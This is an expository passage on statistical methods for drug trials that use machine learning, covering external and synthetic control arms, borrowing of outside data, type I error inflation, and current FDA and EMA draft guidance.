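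It is harder to ensure that the trial and commercial versions of a model select the same patients when the model reads images. Suppose the trial version of a predictive model classifies 250 of every 1,000 patients as positive. The commercial version, running on a different scanner, agrees on 225 of them and adds 75 others. A quarter of the patients who get the drug would then be people the trial excluded. If the drug does nothing for them, the average benefit falls from 5 points in the trial to 3.75 in practice, even though the trial's result was correct. The sponsor can avoid much of this by using the intended commercial version in the trial. Otherwise, it should run both versions on the same samples and show that they select nearly the same patients.

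FDA also wants the label to say how the trial chose its patients and not to overstate how well the marker predicts a response. When a trial used prognostic enrichment, the agency has usually approved the drug for the type of patient studied, and sponsors have often tested it in lower-risk patients later. The drugs generally still worked in those later trials, but often with a smaller effect, so the balance of benefit and risk had to be judged again.

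## Control groups drawn from outside the trial

A trial that uses a model to select its patients normally still has a placebo arm. Some sponsors instead run a single-arm trial, in which everyone takes the drug, and compare the results with an external control, a group of patients from outside the trial. The trial's conclusion then depends on how well those outside patients, or a model trained on them, represent what would have happened to the trial's patients without the drug.

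Sponsors have good reasons to want control groups from outside the trial. A rare disease may have too few patients for two arms, and people with a fatal disease may refuse to risk a placebo. Cost is another reason. *Machine learning models for estimating counterfactuals* (Liu, Dankar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 138 pivotal studies in which the median cost was $17.7 million without a control group and $56.7 million with a placebo arm. It also cites a finding that nearly half of FDA's accelerated approvals in cancer between 1992 and 2020 rested on single-arm trials. According to Clinical Research News' *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI* (2026), the FDA official Khair ElZarrad has noticed sponsors using AI more often to simulate external control arms for rare diseases.

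### What "synthetic control arm" can mean

Companies use this name for at least three things, and a sponsor should always state which it means.

| What replaces the placebo patients | How it would work in the skin trial | A characteristic mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Real outside patients, matched or weighted | Find past patients who resemble the treated ones and compare outcomes | The groups differ in something the records omit |
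| Predicted outcomes, or "virtual controls" | Train a model on past patients, then forecast how each treated patient would have done without the drug | The forecast is out of date or wrong for these patients |
| Generated patients | Have a generative model produce artificial records that resemble the past ones | The analysis counts each artificial record as a new person |

Analysts usually match real patients by propensity score, which is the probability, estimated from a person's traits, that someone like them would be in the trial rather than in the outside records. They then pair each trial patient with an outside patient who has a similar score.

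Generated patients can mislead even when the outside records are perfect. Suppose a sponsor has 100 treated patients and uses 100 outside records to generate 10,000 artificial controls. If the analysis treats these as 10,000 real patients, it ignores the uncertainty that comes from having only 100 real controls, and the type I error rate rises from 2.5% to about 8%. Generating more records doesn't help, because they are all derived from the original 100.

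Economists use a similar name, the synthetic control method, for a different technique that estimates the effect of one event on one place. To judge California's 1988 tobacco control law, they constructed a weighted average of other states that matched California's cigarette sales before the law, then compared California with that average afterwards. The method relies on a long series of measurements before the event, which drug trials rarely have for each patient.

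### The assumptions that replace random assignment

Without random assignment, the sponsor has to assume that the data contain every trait that both affects the outcome and differs between the groups. FDA's 2023 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials*, points out that some of these traits may be unknown, and that known ones, such as smoking, may be missing or recorded differently. Diagnostic methods can also change. Doctors once diagnosed some genetic disorders from symptoms and now find them earlier with a genetic test, so today's patients live longer after diagnosis than past patients did, with or without a drug.

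The groups also have to overlap, meaning every kind of patient in the trial has counterparts outside it. If 98% of the people with a given combination of traits are in the trial, each outside patient with those traits has to stand for 49 treated ones, and the comparison rests on very few people. If there are no counterparts, a prediction model will still produce a forecast, but the forecast will be an extrapolation.

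The trial group and the outside control group need the same outcome, measured in the same way. Suppose a cancer trial scans patients every 6 weeks while ordinary hospitals scan every 12. On average, doctors detect tumour growth about half an interval late, which is 3 weeks in the trial and 6 weeks outside it. An ineffective drug would then look about 3 weeks worse than no drug. Other differences favour the drug, such as when doctors who know that every trial patient is taking it judge borderline cases generously. FDA considers events that need immediate attention, such as strokes, more likely to be recorded reliably in ordinary care.

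The last assumption is that follow-up starts at the same point for both groups. This point is called time zero, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose half of all patients die within 10 months of their previous treatment failing, at a steady rate, and the trial takes 2 months to start giving them a new drug that does nothing. If the sponsor counts from the failure of the previous treatment, 43.5% of the outside patients are alive after a year, compared with 50% of the patients who received the drug, because anyone who died during the 2-month wait never received it. Epidemiologists call such a wait immortal time. A sponsor can avoid this error by including only outside patients who also survived the 2 months and counting from that point for both groups. FDA finds time zero easiest to set when treatment follows a distinct event such as a heart attack, and warns that it may be impossible to set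 when a disease worsens gradually.

### What doubly robust estimation forgives

An analyst who has both outside records and a prediction model can combine them. The steps are to compare each treated patient's outcome with the model's forecast, find out how far the same model misses for outside patients who have been weighted to resemble the treated ones, and subtract that error. In symbols, the estimated effect is

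(1/n₁) × [ Σ over treated patients (Y − m(X)) − Σ over outside patients w(X) × (Y − m(X)) ].

Here n₁ is the number of treated patients, Y is a patient's outcome, X is the patient's traits, and m(X) is the outcome predicted without the drug. The weight w(X) is e(X) ÷ (1 − e(X)), where e(X) is the propensity score.

Suppose the drug has no effect, and 45% of mild cases and 15% of severe cases clear up with or without it. The trial has 200 mild and 100 severe patients, while the outside records have 100 mild and 200 severe. To match the trial's mix, each mild outside patient should get a weight of 2 and each severe one a weight of ½.

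| Forecast | Weights | Treated patients' results minus forecast | Outside patients' results minus forecast | Estimated effect of the worthless drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (45% and 15%) | Right | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Wrong (30% for everyone) | Right | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong (1 for everyone) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | +5 | −5 | +10 |

The estimator is called doubly robust because, in large samples, it is right if either the forecast or the weights are right. When both are slightly wrong, the estimator's remaining error is roughly the product of their errors, so it is practical to use flexible machine learning models for both, with cross-fitting.

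The result in the bottom row also occurs if nobody recorded how severe each case was. Neither model can use a trait that is not in the data, so both are wrong, and the worthless drug appears to gain 10 points. The estimator can correct for a poor model of the measured traits, but not for a missing trait, a lack of overlap, a different outcome or a mismatched time zero.

The method also needs the outside patients' records at the time of the analysis. Liu and colleagues note that a sponsor with only a finished model, trained earlier on other data, therefore cannot use it. Such a sponsor has no way to measure and subtract the model's error.

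### Why more data make a false positive likelier

Suppose a trial compares 100 treated patients with 100 outside patients. The drug does nothing, but the treated patients do better by 0.1 standard deviations because of something nobody measured, such as better nursing. On the skin trial's 100-point scale, that is 2.5 points. The standard error of the difference is √(2/100), or 0.141 standard deviations, so the z-score averages 0.1 ÷ 0.141 = 0.71 instead of zero. It exceeds 1.96 in about 10.5% of trials.

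With n patients per group and an unmeasured difference of d standard deviations between the groups, the type I error rate is 1 − Φ(1.96 − d√(n/2)). Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Unmeasured difference, in standard deviations | 100 per group | 400 per group | 1,600 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | 5.4% | 10.5% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29% | 81% |
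| 0.2 | 29% | 81% | over 99% |

A larger trial reduces the random error but not the unmeasured difference, so the test becomes more likely to give a wrong answer. Adding only outside records has the same effect. With 100 treated patients, a difference of 0.1 and an unlimited number of outside patients, the error rate is about 17%. Training a model on a million records is practically equivalent to having an unlimited number of outside patients.

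The difference could also work against the drug, but that possibility does not cancel the harm. If a difference of 0.1 is equally likely in either direction, the error rate averages 5.4% with 100 patients per group and about 15% with 400.

### What a 2.5% error rate can mean here

Neither a proof nor a simulation can put an upper limit on the actual unmeasured differences between external controls and trial patients, so a sponsor's promise of a 2.5% error rate is a weaker guarantee than it would be in a randomised trial.

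When a trial uses external controls, a claimed false positive rate of 2.5% usually assumes that there is no unmeasured difference between the treated patients and the controls. It would be more honest to claim a rate of at most 2.5% as long as that difference stays below a stated bound. For a bound of 0.1 standard deviations, the sponsor would raise the z-statistic threshold from 1.96 to 2.67 with 100 patients per group, or to 3.37 with 400. Clinicians would still have to judge whether the bound is believable.

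A sponsor could also use past comparisons to estimate how much outside groups tend to differ from randomised ones, and add that spread to the standard error. If the spread is 0.1 standard deviations, the standard error cannot fall below 0.1, however many patients there are. Even an infinitely large trial would then need a true effect of about 0.32 standard deviations to have 90% power. In the skin trial that is 8 points, more than the 7-point gain that 400 randomised patients could detect with 80% power. This supports FDA's view that external controls are more convincing when the expected effect is large.

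Regulators still ask for error control, and FDA's draft says the analysis plan should include it. EMA's *Reflection paper on establishing efficacy based on single-arm trials* (2024) gives p-values less weight than estimates and confidence intervals in such trials, but still calls for control of false positives when a sponsor runs several analyses. At EMA's November 2025 workshop on external controls, several participants questioned whether p-values mean much without randomisation. They have a point, but the rules still help limit a sponsor's choices. If five registries differ from the trial's patients by amounts that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, choosing the registry with the worst outcomes will bias the comparison in the drug's favour by about 0.12 on average. FDA therefore asks sponsors to list every data source they looked at and to justify the ones they rejected.

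At a May 2026 meeting, regulators' statisticians complained that sponsors' proposals for new methods often disregard type I error control and unbiased estimation, according to notes published by EFSPI (2026), the European federation of drug industry statisticians.

### Partial remedies

One check is a negative control, an outcome that the drug cannot affect but a hidden difference between the groups might. A pill for a skin condition should not change how often people go to hospital with injuries, so a difference in those visits would suggest that one group is frailer. Finding no difference is weak reassurance, because a test with 100 patients per group would detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations only about one time in ten.

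Quantitative bias analysis estimates how much of the difference between two groups a specific unrecorded trait could explain. Suppose the skin trial's 480 placebo patients, 144 of whom cleared up, had come from outside records instead, so that 37% of treated patients cleared up against 30% of outside patients. Suppose also that an unrecorded new moisturiser raises the chance of clear skin by 15 percentage points. If 40% of the trial's patients and 10% of the outside patients used it, it explains 15 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 4.5 points of the 7-point gain.

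A tipping-point analysis finds the smallest hidden difference that would overturn the conclusion. Here the lower end of the confidence interval is about 1.1 points, so the result stops being significant if the outside patients' success rate is 1.1 points too low. Few sponsors could rule out an error that small. If the drug had cleared 80% of patients, the hidden difference would have to exceed 40 points, and reviewers could reasonably dismiss it. Of these tools, the tipping point seems the most useful to a regulator, because it narrows an unanswerable question about bias to whether bias of a given size is plausible.

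The most direct way to test an external or predicted control arm is to compare it with the real control arm of a finished randomised trial. Liu and colleagues describe a study that did this for a breast cancer trial, using an existing survival calculator. After recalibration in a similar population, the calculator's predictions closely matched the real control arm. One close match is weak evidence, because the average outcome of a 100-patient control arm is itself uncertain by about ±0.2 standard deviations, so even a perfect match cannot rule out a difference of 0.1. Twenty such tests would give a fair idea of the typical error, but mostly for diseases in which randomisation was possible, and sponsors want external controls mainly for diseases in which it is not.

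### Predicting the missing arm in Crohn's disease

Liu and colleagues tested predicted controls using data from 613 Canadian children with Crohn's disease, an inflammatory disease of the bowel. Of these, 437 had started infliximab and 176 had started adalimumab, a similar drug. The researchers trained five models on the infliximab patients, using 29 variables recorded at the start of treatment. They then predicted how 147 of the adalimumab patients would have done on infliximab, treating the adalimumab group as a single-arm trial. The main outcome was remission without steroids after a year.

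An earlier analysis of the same children used propensity scores to match 147 patients on each drug. It found no clear difference between the drugs, with an odds ratio for remission of 1.4 (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 2.4).

| Model | AUC | Odds ratio with predicted controls |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 0.62 | 1.3 (0.5 to 2.1) |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.62 | 1.1 (0.4 to 1.8) |
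| Random forest | 0.64 | 1.0 (0.4 to 1.7) |
| Logistic regression | 0.62 | 1.0 (0.4 to 1.7) |
| TabPFN (a pre-trained neural network) | 0.65 | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.2) |

TabPFN predicted remission best, but its result was furthest from the matched result, while LightGBM, one of the weakest predictors, came closest. AUC is therefore a poor guide to which model makes the best control group, although the matched result is so uncertain that the true value could be 0.9.

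The researchers also enlarged the training data with generated patients, which raised most models' AUC by up to 10%. Part of that gain may be luck, since they tried 230 enlarged datasets for each generator and chose the amount of generated data using the same kind of score. LightGBM with generated data came closest to the earlier analysis, with an odds ratio of 1.4, but its interval ran from 0.1 to 2.6.

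Liu and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that predicted controls are a "viable and effective substitute" for recruiting patients in a bowel disease trial. Every model found no significant difference, as the earlier analysis had, but the intervals were so wide that this agreement was almost guaranteed. The earlier analysis was not a randomised trial, as they acknowledge, and its matched infliximab patients were among the 437 whose data trained the models, so the two results were not independent. The children on both drugs attended the same hospitals over the same period, which removes most of the drift that a sponsor using old records would face. The researchers call for validation at other hospitals before anyone reuses the model.

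### What FDA and EMA accept

FDA's draft guidance covers trials that compare treated participants with individual records from other trials, registries or routine care, but not trials that add outside data to a randomised control group. FDA warns that in many situations the likelihood of credibly showing that a drug works using only an outside control group "is low", however rare the disease. It makes an exception for diseases known not to improve without treatment. For example, tumours rarely shrink untreated, so a trial without a control arm can treat shrinkage as evidence that the drug works.

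The sponsor should choose the external control and finish the protocol before the trial starts, without seeing the outside patients' outcomes. FDA must also be able to examine each outside patient's data, which can be difficult if another company owns the data. The agency recommends no particular statistical method and cautions that a more complex analysis usually adds assumptions that nobody can check. It advises against using external controls in non-inferiority trials, which depend on small differences that are most easily distorted by hidden bias. FDA still marked the guidance as a draft in March 2026, and it does not appear to be final as of early December.

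EMA's paper on single-arm trials sets a stricter test. The main outcome should be able to "isolate" the effect of the treatment, meaning that it would almost never occur without an effective drug. A cure of hepatitis C passes, since the infection usually persists without treatment. Survival time generally fails because some patients live a long time anyway. Most fluctuating measurements also fail because they can improve without treatment. If patients join when their score is 20 points above their disease's average, and two readings from the same person have a correlation of 0.7, their next reading will be only 14 points above the average, so they will improve by an average of 6 points without any drug.

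If the outcome sometimes occurs without treatment, EMA wants a success threshold that allows for uncertainty in the outside data. For example, if 12 of 400 past patients (3%) recovered without treatment, a cautious sponsor would need a recovery rate above about 5%, the upper end of the confidence interval. EMA considers it "impossible" to formally prove that the estimate is unbiased, even if a sponsor takes every precaution.

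The paper deals only briefly with trials whose protocols include an external control. EMA's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) states that Europe has no specific guidance on them. The planned reflection paper will define terms such as "synthetic data" and "digital twins" and address type I error control. EMA planned to discuss a draft in the last quarter of 2026 and adopt the paper in the second quarter of 2027. Becaris Publishing reported that regulators in the UK and Japan have also published drafts or recommendations.

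Neither agency has endorsed predicted controls as a general replacement for patients. Pink Sheet's *US FDA ‘Thinking Deeply’ On ‘Digital Twins’ As Placebo Control* reported that FDA's cancer centre was open to the idea but not ready to embrace it.

### Decisions that turned on an external control

An external control was convincing for Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy. Most untreated infants with the severe form of the disease die or need permanent help with breathing by age two. FDA approved the therapy based on open-label trials that used a patient registry as the comparator, according to Citizen Portal's summary of an FDA panel. The untreated course was so well known and so bad that no plausible hidden difference between the trial and registry patients could have explained the results.

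In 2022, the FDA declined to approve omburtamab, an antibody for a childhood cancer that had spread to the brain and its lining. The sponsor had compared survival in a single-arm trial with survival in a German registry. The FDA's advisers had voted 16 to 0 that the evidence was insufficient, largely because the two groups differed in ways the analysis could not correct for.

Externally controlled trials are still a small share of submissions. Walker reported in *FDA releases latest figures on real-world evidence use in regulatory submissions* that FDA's drug centre received 31 study protocols using data from routine care or registries in fiscal 2025, of which five were for externally controlled trials. The centre also acted on ten applications containing such evidence. The evidence contributed to approval in four, and the centre rejected or refused to review five, though it is unclear from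 the figures whether the outside data were the reason.

The hardest current case is AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026) reported that the application rests on three years of data from two early-phase studies, compared with propensity-matched patients from the Enroll-HD registry. Five weeks before FDA accepted the application, the therapy missed its primary endpoint at four years. FDA had reversed its position on the evidence more than once, and Bell's *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (2026) linked the latest reversal to the departure of Makary and Prasad. The agency's new leaders had to judge how much hidden bias was plausible, a question on which reasonable people can disagree, whereas a randomised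 trial would have given them an error rate they could not easily dispute.

In October, FDA also announced a framework for more flexible reviews of rare disease drugs (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). The agency is due to decide on AMT-130 by 1 May 2027. The trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit had not yet enrolled any patients when FDA accepted the application.

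## Adding outside data to a randomised control group

A sponsor can also keep a smaller randomised placebo arm and add outside patients to it. Statisticians call this a hybrid control design, and they call using the outside data borrowing. Unlike a single-arm trial, this design lets the sponsor check whether the outside data still fit by comparing them with the randomised placebo patients, although this check is weaker than it looks.

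The skin trial uses a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 200 patients per arm, it has 80% power to detect a 7-point gain. If the sponsor instead randomises 200 patients to the drug and only 100 to placebo, power falls to 63%. Suppose the sponsor also has records of 100 past placebo patients, who improved by 12 points on average, and must decide how much weight to give those records.

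### Three ways to set the weight

Under test-then-pool, the sponsor tests whether the old and new placebo patients differ significantly, and pools them unless they do, in which case it discards the old patients' data. In this trial, it would pool them unless their averages differed by more than 6.9 points.

The other two methods are Bayesian. A Bayesian analysis combines a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is known before the trial, with the trial's data to get a posterior, which describes what is known afterwards. A power prior counts each outside patient as a fixed fraction of a trial patient. With a fraction of one half, the 100 records count as 50 patients. If the new placebo patients improve by 17 points, the control estimate is (100 × 17 + 50 × 12) ÷ 150 = 15.3 points.

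A robust mixture prior combines a prior built from past patients with a vague prior that carries about as much information as a single patient. The trial's data then shift the weight on each prior. If the sponsor starts with 50% on each and the new placebo patients improve by 12 points, the weight on the prior from past patients rises to 88%. It rises to 73% if they improve by 17 points and falls to 12% if they improve by 22.

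The width of the vague part of the prior needs care. Making it ten times wider would raise the weight on the past patients at 22 points from 12% to 56%, even though a wider prior looks more cautious. This happens because a very wide prior gives every particular result a low probability, so weight shifts to the part based on the past patients.

A machine learning model can supply the prior in any of these methods. A locked model forecasts how the trial's own patients would do on placebo, and the average forecast replaces the 12 points. This can be better than the raw average if, for example, the new trial enrols more severe cases. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which the sponsor of a proposed multiple sclerosis trial in children modelled how relapse rates vary with age, to make data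 from adult trials more relevant.

### When placebo patients do better than before

Suppose the drug does nothing, but care has improved and the new placebo patients really improve by 17 points, not 12. Statisticians call a clash like this between the outside data and the new data prior-data conflict. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, give a formula for its effect when the weight is fixed. In slightly simpler notation, the type I error rate is

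1 − Φ[(1.96 × SE − w × d) ÷ S].

d is how much better the new placebo patients do than the old ones, and w is the share of the control estimate that comes from the old ones. SE is the standard error used in the analysis, which includes uncertainty about the past average. S is the standard deviation of the estimated treatment effect over repeated trials with the same past records. If the 100 records count in full, w is 0.5, SE is 2.5 points and S is 2.17 points. With d = 5, the error rate is 1 − Φ(1.11), or about 13%.

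The table compares the methods for the same 100 records. Power is for a 7-point gain.

| How the past patients count | Power, new placebo average 12 | Type I error, average 12 | Type I error, average 17 | Type I error, average 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 63% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| In full | 83% | 1.2% | 13% | 52% |
| Power prior, one half | 76% | 1.5% | 6.8% | 21% |
| Test-then-pool | 83% | 1.3% | 13% | 10% |
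| Robust mixture, 50% | 78% | 1.4% | 7.4% | 5.9% |

Borrowing data from past patients raises power and lowers the type I error rate if those patients match the randomised controls perfectly, but otherwise every method has a type I error rate above 2.5%.

Test-then-pool gives almost no protection against a 5-point difference. With two groups of 100, the test misses a difference that small 78% of the time. When it does detect the difference, the new placebo patients have usually done especially well by luck, and a useless drug was unlikely to pass in those trials anyway. At a difference of 7.5 points, the error rate is about 21%.

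The mixture does better, but its type I error still peaks at around 8%, when the difference is 6 or 7 points. Both methods do worst when the conflict is moderate, because it is then large enough to do harm but hard to detect. A sponsor that simulated only a perfect match and a huge conflict would miss these cases.

Conflict in the other direction reduces power. If the new placebo patients improve by only 7 points and the records count in full, power falls to about 43%, well below what the trial would have had without the records.

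### Why strict control leaves nothing to gain

Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) proved in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* that borrowing outside data typically cannot increase power while the type I error is kept at 2.5%. This holds even for methods that borrow only when the outside data agree with the trial's own.

Their example is a trial of 40 children that asks whether more than 20% respond to a drug, with a 5% limit on the type I error. Without outside data, the best test requires at least 13 responders, and its actual error rate is 4.3%. They then suppose that 12 of 40 adults responded in an earlier trial. The adult result is fixed before the first child enrols, so any borrowing method, however it adapts, amounts to a rule about which numbers of responding children count as a success.

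Suppose borrowing lowers the requirement from 13 to 12. This raises the power from 69% to 79% if 35% of children really respond, but it also raises the type I error from 4.3% to 8.8%. The sponsor could get exactly the same trial by lowering the requirement to 12 without using the adult data. If the type I error has to stay within 5%, the requirement goes back to 13.

The proof depends on three conditions, and the disputes about borrowing are mostly about whether they should apply.

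- The outside data are fixed. If the adult data were still random and came from the same distribution as the children's, a gain would be possible. As Kopp-Schneider and colleagues point out, that would amount to analysing the adults and children as one trial.
- A uniformly most powerful test exists, meaning a single test that beats all others at the same error rate whatever the true effect. This is true of many one-sided comparisons with one outcome. For others, including two groups with yes-or-no outcomes, the same argument works among "unbiased" tests, which reject at least as often when the drug works as when it doesn't. It is not true of basket trials, which test one drug in several diseases at once. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) therefore finds some justification for borrowing between the diseases, though it adds that a multiple testing procedure may be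 better if control must be strict.
- Control is strict, meaning that the limit holds for every possible placebo average, however implausible.

### The dispute

People who favour strict control can accept this result. In their view, if borrowing gains nothing at a 2.5% error rate, the sponsor should recruit the patients or openly ask the regulator for a looser limit. *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo, 2023) suggests finding the type I error rate of the design that borrows, giving the design without borrowing the same error rate, and comparing their power. The mixture in the table has 78% power and a worst-case error rate of about 8%. An ordinary test on the same 300 patients would have 82% power at that 8% error rate.

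Others argue that the worst case is not the relevant one. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) holds that trust in the outside information may justify a "reasonable" inflation of the error rate, if that inflation has been quantified. Some trialists accept the inflation. *Bayesian methods*, a paper about the sepsis trial TIGRIS, acknowledges that using an earlier trial as the prior raises both power and type I error, and that a stricter threshold would cancel the gain in power. The prior in TIGRIS favours the treatment itself, which is a stronger assumption than a prior about placebo patients.

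According to Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, the biostatistician Frank Harrell argues that tying Bayesian decisions to type I error causes confusion, because decision-makers need the probability that the drug works given the data. That fairly describes what a regulator wants to know, but the calculated probability is only as reliable as the prior, which the sponsor usually proposes.

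A middle course, as with external controls, is to control the type I error rate only over a plausible range of differences between past and current placebo patients. Suppose clinicians agree that today's placebo patients could do at most 3 points better than the past ones. If the sponsor counts the past records in full and raises the z-score threshold from 1.96 to 2.30, the type I error stays within 2.5% across that range. Power is then 72% if the past patients match today's, compared with 63% without the records. The gain disappears if the range is about 4 points, and at 5 points the sponsor would do better to ignore the records. Borrowing is therefore worthwhile here only if clinicians can rule out a shift of more than about a sixth of a standard deviation, and few diseases have records good enough for that.

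Calderazzo and colleagues propose a cap instead. The sponsor borrows fully unless doing so would make the test looser than an ordinary test at a chosen limit, such as 5%. In the skin trial, a 5% cap gives 73% power, and the error rate is 1.2% if the past patients match and never more than 5%. An ordinary 5% test has 74% power, so the past patients add no power here either, but they do reduce false positives when they match. The cap has to be above 2.5%, or the design would be worse than not borrowing at all.

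The plausible range seems the best of these options for a confirmatory trial, because it depends on a question that clinicians can answer. The cap is a sensible safeguard in case they are wrong. *Testing for treatment effect twice using internal and external controls* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers a form of tipping-point analysis as another check.

### What the regulators' drafts say

In its January 2026 draft on Bayesian methods, FDA says the usual 2.5% limit on the type I error rate "may not be applicable or appropriate" when a trial borrows information. It thinks calibrating to the type I error rate can suit designs that use Bayesian methods for complex adaptations or start from a prior with little information.

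Other designs usually require the posterior probability of a large enough benefit to exceed some level. FDA writes this as Pr(d > a) > c, where d is now the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts and c is the required probability. A sponsor and FDA can set c by deciding how large a chance they can tolerate that the drug is ineffective, or by weighing the harm of each kind of mistake.

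If FDA and the sponsor agree not to calibrate to type I error, FDA wants other operating characteristics, averaged over a prior. These include Bayesian power, the average probability of meeting the success criterion, and the probability of a correct decision, the share of successful trials in which the drug really works. Both depend heavily on what the sponsor assumes. In the skin trial with the mixture prior, if half of such drugs work and the past patients match, the drug really works in about 98% of successful trials. If one drug in ten works and placebo patients have improved by 5 points, the figure is 54%. FDA therefore distinguishes the prior in the final analysis from the "design priors" used to test it, and says sponsors should also consider pessimistic design priors.

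FDA's other requests are demanding:

- a strong justification for borrowing, including why a trial without it isn't feasible
- a review of all the relevant evidence, including unfavourable evidence, with reasons for every source the sponsor left out
- typically, data on individual patients
- simulations of prior-data conflict that include a drug with no effect
- analyses with more and less borrowing
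- the prior's effective sample size, meaning the number of patients whose data would carry the same information

FDA advises against using the rise in type I error to measure how much a design borrows, partly because a prior that assumes a benefit is inconsistent with a calculation that assumes none. That reason applies to TIGRIS but not to a hybrid control, whose prior concerns only the placebo patients and is compatible with an ineffective drug. FDA also says that adaptive methods borrow little when the data conflict, which reduces the inflation, but moderate conflict appears to be an exception in the table. A sponsor with a hybrid design should report the type I error under conflict whatever else it reports.

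The E20 draft, which FDA published for ICH, covers Bayesian methods only in adaptive trials. According to a footnote, the section on these methods "is not fully harmonized" and their broad use may not be justified in all situations. When a Bayesian method only guides the adaptations, ICH expects ordinary type I error control. When a trial borrows outside data, ICH wants the prior and the success criteria to ensure "control of the chances of false positive conclusions". It also wants simulations of those chances under various degrees of conflict between the outside data and the trial data, a stated maximum amount of borrowing, and a description of the results that would lead to no borrowing.

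The two drafts could conflict over that phrase. FDA notes that in a Bayesian framework, the probability of a false positive is calculated among successful trials, not among ineffective drugs. A sponsor could cite E20's wording for either meaning, so it would help if ICH clarified which one it intends.

FDA's Bayesian draft, like E20, does not appear to be final as of early December 2026. FDA requested comments by 13 March (Federal Register, 2026). Drugmakers want the draft to say explicitly that Bayesian methods are not only for children and rare diseases (RAPS, 2026). According to the draft, sponsors have most often proposed informative priors in those areas, and FDA will consider other areas case by case.

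### When the prior comes from a machine learning model

FDA's draft has no section on machine learning, but the issues it raises about priors also apply to a model's forecasts. The sponsor has to show that the forecasts are right on average, that their stated uncertainty is accurate, and that the effective sample size follows from that uncertainty.

Calibration matters more here than the ability to rank patients. A model that underestimates every patient's outcome by 5 points has the same correlation with the outcome as it would without that error. This error is harmless when the forecast is a covariate in the analysis, but when the forecast is a prior for the placebo arm, it does as much harm as a 5-point improvement in care. The model also has to be calibrated for the kind of patient the trial enrols. If it predicts outcomes that are too poor for mild cases and too good for severe ones,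 it can be right on average in the old records but wrong in a trial that recruits mostly mild cases.

A forecast's uncertainty is easy to understate. Suppose the sponsor trains its model on 20,000 records, and patients' outcomes have a standard deviation of 25 points. Sampling error in the average forecast is then only about 0.2 points, and software could report a prior worth 20,000 patients. But adding records doesn't reduce hidden differences between trials. If those differences typically make the forecast miss a new placebo group's true average by 2.5 points, the prior's effective sample size is (25 ÷ 2.5)² = 100 patients.

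Overstating this number inflates the type I error. Suppose the misses vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the analysis assumes the model's stated uncertainty is correct.

| Patients the prior claims to be worth | Average type I error |
|---|---|
| 100 (honest) | 2.5% |
| 400 | 6.6% |
| 20,000 | 13% |

An accurate prior keeps the error rate at 2.5% on average over the possible misses, though not for each one. A Bayesian design with borrowing can guarantee no more than this, and only if we know how large the misses are.

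To estimate how far the model's average forecast tends to miss, a sponsor can run the locked model on the placebo arms of finished trials that were not used to develop it, and compare the average forecast with the average outcome in each. The number of trials matters much more than the number of patients. If the misses in five large trials have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.5 to 7.2 points. The prior could then be worth from about 12 to 280 patients. A cautious sponsor would plan on a number near the bottom of that range, and might find that the model isn't worth using.

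FDA also suggests that it can help to settle the details of borrowing before seeing the results of the trials being borrowed from. A team that has trained a model on those results can't do this, but a separate group could fix the weight and the cap before it sees any forecasts. The protocol should also state the formula that turns the forecasts into a prior, because the prior's centre depends on who enrols and won't be known until recruitment ends.

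## Predicted or model-read outcomes as the trial's result

When a sponsor borrows outside data, a bad forecast distorts only the estimate for the placebo arm. A model can also supply outcomes for the trial's own patients, in both arms. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, but it doesn't guarantee that the model makes the same mistakes in each.

Four different jobs go under the name of outcome prediction.

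| Job | What the model does in the skin trial | What anyone can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an outcome | Judges from a week-12 photograph whether the skin is clear | An expert's judgement of the same patient |
| Filling in a missing outcome | Estimates the week-12 result of someone who left the trial | Nothing, for that patient |
| Forecasting a later outcome | Predicts the week-12 result from a week-4 photograph | The week-12 result, if the trial waits for it |
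| Forecasting the trial's success | Estimates the probability that the trial will pass its test | One result, at the end |

Model readings, imputed outcomes and early forecasts of patients' outcomes can all be used to compare the trial's arms, so errors in them can make an ineffective drug look effective. A forecast of whether the trial will succeed is not used in that comparison.

### Errors that both arms share and errors that they don't

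Suppose 30% of patients on a drug and 20% on placebo truly respond, and a model classifies the responses from images. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, so it misses 10% of responders and wrongly counts 10% of non-responders. The measured response rate is then 34% on the drug (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70%) and 26% on placebo (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%).

The ten-point gain has shrunk to eight because the model's errors multiply the true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here. If the drug does nothing, both arms come out at 26% and the type I error stays at 2.5%. But the errors reduce power, so a trial with 90% power needs about 685 patients per arm with this model, compared with about 390 with a perfect reader.

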